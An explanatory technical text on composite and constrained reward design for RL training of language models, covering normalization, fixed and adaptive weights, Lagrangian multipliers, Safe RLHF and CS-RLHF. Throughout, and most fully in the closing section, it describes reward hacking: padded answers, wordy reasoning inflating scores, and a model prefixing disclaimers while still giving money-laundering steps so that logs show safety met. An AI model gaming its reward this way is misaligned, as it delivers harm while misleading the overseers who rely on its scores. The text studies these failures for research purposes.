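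Giving every component the same spread can also cause problems. Suppose half of a group's 16 answers are correct, and all use the required format except one correct answer. Because format failures are rare in this group, the format component has a small standard deviation, and dividing by it turns the single failure into a penalty of 3.87. That answer gains 1 for correctness, so its sum is −2.87, while each wrong answer in the right format gets −0.74. GRPO would have given all nine of these answers −0.88. *What Broke & Why* reports the same weakness from training a search agent, where separate normalization gave correctness no more weight than avoiding redundancy, and the agent stopped prioritizing correctness.

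### Components that are easy to satisfy

Some components are also much easier to satisfy than others. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write programs. The reward for correct formatting soon approached its maximum, while the reward for passing tests stayed near zero. Once every answer in a group earns the format point, that component can't distinguish between them, so the training signal has to come from the tests. If every answer also fails the tests, the model learns nothing from that group.

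The easy component can lower performance on the harder one before it saturates. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one point for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model earned nearly every length point within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

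In a model with 7 billion parameters, cutting the weight of the length point from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. *JudgePanel* (2026) points out another drawback of fixed weights, which is that the weight of a saturated component has no effect but still doesn't move to the harder components. *JudgePanel* therefore shifts weight during training towards the components furthest from their targets.

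Liu and colleagues had more success when they awarded the length point only to correct answers. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Before training, the model was 55.4% accurate and 85.6% of its answers were over the limit. *What Broke & Why* also recommends such a condition. It compares four ways of combining components, and the only one that worked was giving the secondary rewards strictly for correct answers.

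Awarding the length point only if the answer passes the correctness check adds some of the redundancy that a plain sum lacks, because a short wrong answer then loses both the length point and the correctness point. But both points depend on the same check, so a wrong answer that passes it still gets both.

Scores for the quality of a model's reasoning need similar care. *PAPO* (2026) describes a run in which such a score fed directly into the reward. Accuracy rose to 44.0% by step 300. The answers then became much longer, because wordy answers scored higher, and after step 600 accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the reward reached its maximum. *PAPO* proposes scoring the reasoning of correct answers only and comparing those scores with one another. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) likewise supplements normalization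 with a veto against reward hacking and conditions that depend on the prompt.

### Reading the separate scores

A composite reward has a practical advantage over a single learned score because a developer can see how each component changes. If the total rises while accuracy on held-out questions falls, *What Broke & Why* advises checking the log of each component to find the one that the system is exploiting. In the translation experiment, the readability score rose while the accuracy score fell, which suggests where to look. Five helpfulness models don't help a developer locate the problem in this way, because their scores are all meant to measure the same thing.

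Developers need the raw scores for this, because normalized ones are hard to interpret. A correct answer gets a normalized correctness score of 1 when half the answers in its group are correct, but 3.87 when it is the only correct answer among 16. A normalized score can therefore fall just because the other answers improved.

A component's name can also be misleading. The readability score in the translation experiment was meant for Japanese text, but it gave an English sentence 0.99. A developer who saw only that score would have thought the model was writing unusually clear Japanese.

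Separate scores cannot reveal a problem that none of the components measures. In the IFTrain run, a log of each constraint's score would have shown steady improvement while the answers shrank to a few words. Goldstein and colleagues noticed the collapse because they read some of the answers and tracked their length, which was not part of the reward.

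## A limit on each component

A developer who can see each component's score separately can also decide how far training should raise it. Suppose the mathematics tutor's reward includes a score for detail. While the tutor skips steps that students need, a higher detail score usually means a better answer. Once the tutor explains every step, it can raise the score further only by padding. With a fixed weight, a point gained by padding adds as much to the total reward as a point gained by explaining a needed step.

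*Constrained* training instead changes the weights as it goes, to keep each component's score within a chosen limit.

### Floors, ceilings and targets

The standard form of the problem is

maximize v₀ subject to v₁ ≥ b₁, …, v_N ≥ b_N.

Here v₀ is the system's average score on whatever the developer wants to maximize, v₁ to v_N are its average scores on the other components, and b₁ to b_N are the limits. The usual way to solve it is to add the limits to the objective, which gives the *Lagrangian*:

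L = v₀ + μ₁(v₁ − b₁) + … + μ_N(v_N − b_N).

The numbers μ₁ to μ_N are called *multipliers* and can't be negative. The algorithm updates the system to make L larger and the multipliers to make L smaller. If v₁ is below its limit, the bracket is negative, so L falls as μ₁ grows. If v₁ is above its limit, L falls as μ₁ shrinks. Each multiplier is therefore a weight that adjusts during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (limit − average score).

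Suppose the limit on detail is 0.60, the current weight is 0.50 and the step size is 2. If the average detail score is 0.50, it is 0.10 below the limit, so the new weight is 0.50 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.70. Training now favours detailed answers more strongly, and the average rises to 0.70. The next update lowers the weight to 0.70 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.50. If the average stays at 0.70, the following update lowers the weight to 0.30.

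This changes which answers training reinforces. For example, a padded answer might score 0.6 for clarity and 0.9 for detail, while a concise one scores 0.8 and 0.5. If clarity has a weight of 1 and detail has a weight of 0.70, the padded answer wins by 1.23 to 1.15. If the weight on detail is 0.30 instead, the concise answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87.

A limit can be a floor, a ceiling or a target:

- A *floor* requires at least a given score, such as a minimum level of safety. The component's weight can fall to zero but no lower, so nothing pushes the score back down if it keeps rising for other reasons.
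- A *ceiling* allows at most a given score. Its multiplier acts as a penalty, which grows when the score passes the limit.
- A *target* requires a particular value. Its multiplier can become negative, so training raises the score when it is too low and lowers it when it is too high.

### An experiment with two components

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas in what they believed was the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards. They trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, to write the next line of an everyday conversation, using about 35,000 training examples from DailyDialog, a collection of written dialogues.

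The reward had two components, both comparing the system's line with the real next line. The first was METEOR, a standard machine translation measure that scores overlap in words, synonyms and phrasing. The second, the intent component, gave 1 point if a classifier assigned both lines to the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 otherwise.

Moskovitz and colleagues averaged six automatic measures, three of wording and three of diversity, instead of using human ratings. They did not try to model human preferences. They chose measures for which Goodhart's law would hold for both components, meaning that raising either one too far would lower the average. The experiment can therefore show whether limits help when these components become harmful, but not that they become harmful in real conversations.

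To locate the limits, they trained systems on METEOR alone and on intent alone, five times each and without a KL penalty. In both cases the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the component's value when the evaluation score peaks its *proxy point*.

The single-component peaks may not be the best limits for a system trained on both components, because raising one score can also change the other. Suppose quality depends on detail x and length y as (2x − x²) + (2y − 4y²), which is highest at x = 1 and y = 0.25. If training on detail alone increases length equally, so that y = x, quality becomes 4x − 5x² and peaks at x = 0.4. A developer who looked only at detail would set its limit at 0.4, far below the best value of 1, because the added length lowers quality by more than the added detail raises it.

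Moskovitz and colleagues therefore plotted the evaluation score against both components at once. They fitted a smooth surface to the data from all ten runs, ignored regions with little data, and took the highest point as the joint limit. This differed from the two separate peaks, and training towards the joint limits worked better than training towards the separate ones. They attribute the difference to correlation between the components, which is plausible, but they did not vary the correlation to test this. The joint limit is also a prediction from the fitted surface, and the ten runs may not have reached it.

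They then compared five ways of training:

| Method | What training maximizes | Limits on METEOR and intent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Weighted sum of the components | None |
| PPO-SAT | Closeness of the components to their limits | None, but a fixed-weight penalty for missing them |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting system | Floors |
| All-PPO | Weighted sum of the components | Ceilings |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting system | Targets |

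Ordinary PPO also limited its KL divergence, whereas μ-PPO and ξ-PPO minimized it. These two methods changed the system only as much as needed to reach the limits, which resembles the remedy of holding unlisted qualities constant.

The multipliers were unstable at first, so Moskovitz and colleagues kept each floor's weight between 0 and 1 and each target's between −1 and 1. They weighted closeness to the starting system at 2 minus the sum of the two component weights. Closeness therefore counts for only 0.2 when both weights are 0.9, and training concentrates on the components. If both weights fall to 0.1, closeness counts for 1.8 and training pulls the system back toward the starting system.

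ξ-PPO and μ-PPO achieved the highest evaluation scores, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. The intent score under μ-PPO kept rising past its limit, as a floor allows, which may explain the gap. All-PPO kept both scores below their ceilings but did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. In one of its runs, the scores and weights swung widely.

Locating the limits took ten runs, so to keep the comparison fair, PPO and PPO-SAT, which have no limits, each got ten runs to find good fixed weights. PPO's weights suited only the training length they were chosen for, and ξ-PPO held up better than PPO when training continued for three times as long.

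Setting both limits 10% lower made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner. Setting them 10% higher also gave worse results, because the system kept increasing scores that no longer tracked the evaluation. The method therefore depends on fairly accurate limits.

The sample outputs give little reason to think the conversations became good. In one, a person says they really wanted to get into New York University but were turned down. The ξ-PPO system asks what they did, and the μ-PPO system asks what they plan to do in college.

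### Finding the limits without many evaluations

A developer needs measurements of target quality to find the limits, and such measurements are scarce. Moskovitz and colleagues took them throughout ten training runs. If the reward had a single component, a developer who could take that many measurements might simply stop training when quality peaks.

The researchers argue that stopping early may not suit every component of a composite reward, because the components reach their useful limits at different times. Stopping when METEOR peaks may be too early or too late for intent. They also reduced the number of runs by searching for the limits while a single system trains.

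The search uses the Nelder-Mead method, which needs only the evaluation score at a few points. With two components, it starts from three pairs of limits, the corners of a triangle. The developer trains the system towards each pair in turn and evaluates it there. The method then replaces the worst pair with its mirror image on the other side of the triangle. Suppose the pairs for intent and METEOR are (0.44, 0.18), (0.46, 0.20) and (0.42, 0.20), and the last is the worst. The midpoint of the other two is (0.45, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.48, 0.18). If the new pair is very good, the search goes further in that direction, and if it is poor, the triangle shrinks.

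The single run did well after 256,000 training steps. ξ-PPO's ten preliminary runs and final run took 128,000 steps each, or about 1.4 million in total. To make the search work, Moskovitz and colleagues started it close to the untrained system's scores, because it otherwise produced pairs that no system could reach, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They also capped the time spent on each pair at an eighth of the run.

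The search still needs an evaluation at every new pair it reaches, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. In one run, the search settled on a pair that was better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The range of reachable pairs was also small, so the first triangle may already have contained a decent one. More components would make the search harder. With ten, it needs 11 evaluations before its first move, and errors in human ratings could send it in the wrong direction.

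### A limit on one learned reward model

METEOR is a fixed formula, whereas most developers train against learned reward models. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested ξ-PPO with learned reward models of 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They trained Alpaca-7B and used a gold model with 8 billion parameters. To set the target, they ran ordinary PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked in each run, and chose the most cautious of these values.

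They also clipped the multiplier at −1 and 1 instead of squeezing the weights as in the original method. Their training used large batches and few steps, so squeezing made the multiplier respond too slowly.

The proxy reward stayed near its target, but the gold reward kept changing. Training was unstable, and the length of the answers varied unpredictably. Dai and colleagues conclude that the proxy reward alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

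The proxy reward can stay the same while quality changes because many systems have the same average score. A tutor can average 0.60 by giving clear explanations or by mixing good answers with padded ones. Minimizing the KL divergence should favour whichever of these systems is closest to the starting point, but an unstable multiplier can move training from one to another.

In the same paper, Dai and colleagues used a language model fitted to the reward model's training data to identify answers containing tokens that were very unlikely in that data. They then compared answers produced during training with answers from the original system. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72% to 76% of comparisons without such tokens, but on only 58% to 62% of comparisons with them. Answers containing these tokens became more common as training went on, so the same proxy reward became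 weaker evidence of quality.

These results don't refute the method of Moskovitz and colleagues, which was designed to balance several components. Dai and colleagues used it as a baseline for their own method, with an altered multiplier and only one component. But if the relation between score and quality shifts during training, a limit measured in earlier runs may be wrong in the next one, however many components there are.

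### A limit on harm

A limit is more natural when a developer already knows what level is acceptable. Safe RLHF, a framework from 2024, trains one model to score helpfulness and a separate *cost model* to score harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes the training as maximizing average helpfulness subject to a ceiling on average cost, with a multiplier that adjusts during training. In the original Safe RLHF, a positive cost means an answer is unsafe, and the ceiling is zero.

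With separate scores, the developer doesn't have to choose a fixed weighting of helpfulness against harm. But the limit applies only to the average cost, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. Suppose 80% of prompts are harmless and the system's answers to them have a cost of −2 each. The other 20% ask for dangerous help, and the system provides it every time at a cost of 5. The average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 5 = −0.6, so the system satisfies the limit while complying with every dangerous request.

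*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives an example in which the optimal solution includes unsafe outputs. A system chooses between two answers. One earns a reward of 1 but has a safety score of −0.7, and the other earns no reward and has a safety score of 0.3. The average safety score must be at least zero, which allows the unsafe answer up to 30% of the time. Because that answer earns more, the optimal system gives it exactly 30% of the time.

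A cost score that runs only from 0 to 1 weakens such offsets, because a very safe answer can no longer cancel several harmful ones. If the ceiling on average cost is 0.05, at most 5% of answers can have a cost of 1, which could still be far too many for a medical assistant.

### A fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues criticize the multiplier for a different reason. Standard theory guarantees that the limit holds on average over the successive versions of the system that training produces, whereas developers release only one version. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the multiplier with a large fixed penalty:

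maximize R − λ · max(C, 0),

where R is average helpfulness and C is the amount by which average cost exceeds its limit. Below the limit, cost has no effect on training, and above it, every unit of excess costs λ.

The guarantee holds because a system that satisfies the limit incurs no penalty, so the best system under this objective earns at least as much reward as the best one that satisfies the limit. Its penalty can't be larger than the extra reward it gains by exceeding the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, the extra reward is at most 10, so λ = 1,000 keeps the excess to 0.01 or less. Pandit and colleagues state the same bound for rewards that can also be negative, but the extra reward can then be as large as 20, so this argument needs λ = 2,000.

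The theorem applies to the best possible system, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues also say they used a moderate λ and did not calculate it from the range of rewards. With λ = 10 and rewards from 0 to 10, the guarantee would allow an excess of 1, the entire range of their cost score.

Their method does not limit the cost of individual outputs either, because C is still an average. In the example with 20% dangerous prompts, C is −0.6, so the penalty is zero. A developer could instead penalize each answer for its own excess cost. The dangerous answers would then contribute 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the average penalty, and the harmless answers could not offset this.

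Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only on average. They argue that a strict limit on every answer would make training brittle, because it would depend on the worst violation. Such a limit also makes the cost model's errors more harmful, because every good answer it wrongly flags loses reward. A limit that can be checked exactly, such as a cap of 300 words, doesn't have this problem.

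In a test with 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's more often than the reverse. On harmlessness, CS-RLHF won 677 comparisons, lost 455 and tied 40, and on helpfulness it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67. CS-RLHF also used a new cost model, so these results can't show how much the fixed penalty contributed. On 120 unseen prompts designed to get round safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but this count relied on the same cost model used to train CS-RLHF.

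### Why the last version can miss the limit

Multipliers tend to overshoot. While a system is below a safety floor, the weight on safety grows with every update, so it is largest when the system reaches the floor. The system then keeps getting safer while the weight falls, and by the time the system drops below the floor again, the weight may be too small to keep it at the floor.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple problem in which one player chooses x to maximize x·y and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps at the same time, they spiral away from it. With a step size of 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step and doubles after about 140 steps.

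Averaging can hide violations of the safety floor. If a system alternates between scoring 0.3 above the floor and 0.3 below it, its average score meets the floor exactly. A developer could reproduce that average by choosing a saved version at random for each prompt, but half of the answers would come from a version that misses the floor.

Li and colleagues adjust each update by predicting the next one. In their experiment, they updated the multiplier using twice the current shortfall minus the previous one, instead of the current shortfall alone. If the shortfall has dropped from 0.10 to 0.04, the usual update still raises the multiplier in proportion to 0.04. The predictive update uses 2 × 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.02, so it starts to lower the multiplier before the system reaches the floor.

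They prove that with suitable step sizes, the last version's distance from the solution shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The proof allows any number of constraints, but the suggested step size shrinks with the square root of that number. It also assumes that some system can satisfy all the constraints with room to spare. If two constraints conflict, no such system exists, and the multipliers may keep growing.

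For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the last version ends up within some distance of the solution. That distance depends on errors in the updates and on the smallest probability the system assigns to any answer. This probability is extremely small for long texts, so the guarantee may be weak in practice.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and only one constraint. Li and colleagues chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Under those conditions, their method met the safety limit with competitive helpfulness, while the standard method ended up less safe. This supports the claim that prediction stabilizes training, but it doesn't show how much a developer with well-chosen step sizes would gain. Li and colleagues also scored the results with the same reward and cost models they used in training, so the experiment could not detect exploitation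 of either model.

### When the limit relies on a faulty component

A multiplier can enforce only the score it receives. That experiment used the cost model from Safe RLHF, which Pandit and colleagues argue reacts more to words than to meaning. One test answer said that nobody could realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and recommended calling a locksmith. Human annotators had labelled the answer safe, but the cost model scored it 0.80 and classified it as unsafe.

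Pandit and colleagues trace part of the problem to training on comparisons. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the cost model learns to give the slightly less safe one a higher cost, and that cost can rise above zero. The model also learns from a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer, but comparisons can outnumber labels. Ten answers, for example, have ten labels and 45 possible pairs. Pandit and colleagues train their own cost model only on the labels.

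They tested both cost models on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF system. Safe RLHF's cost model accepted 94, and human experts judged 86 of those safe. The new cost model accepted 786, and the experts judged 714 of those safe, so the older model had rejected at least 628 safe answers. The older model rejected 906 answers in total, which is odd because the system was trained to satisfy it. The choice of prompts, or the way the test converted the scores, may explain part of this.

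If a cost model rejects safe answers, the system becomes less helpful, and if it accepts harmful ones, the system can exploit the error. For example, a cost model that reacts mainly to suspicious words lets the system lower its measured cost by avoiding those words or adding a disclaimer while keeping the harmful instructions. The result could look like one answer from the Safe RLHF system, which describes money laundering as highly illegal, advises against it, and then explains how to move the money through a series of accounts.

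The multiplier can increase the reward for such an exploit. Suppose a disclaimer lowers an answer's measured cost by 0.5 but leaves the harm unchanged. At a multiplier of 1, the disclaimer adds 0.5 to the reward. If the average cost stays above its ceiling, the multiplier might rise to 4, and the disclaimer then adds 2. As more answers include the disclaimer, the measured average falls below the ceiling, and the multiplier shrinks towards zero. Training then puts little or no pressure on the system to remove the harmful instructions, and the logs show that it has met its safety limit. Only a measurement independent of the cost model, such as experts reading a sample of answers, would reveal the failure.
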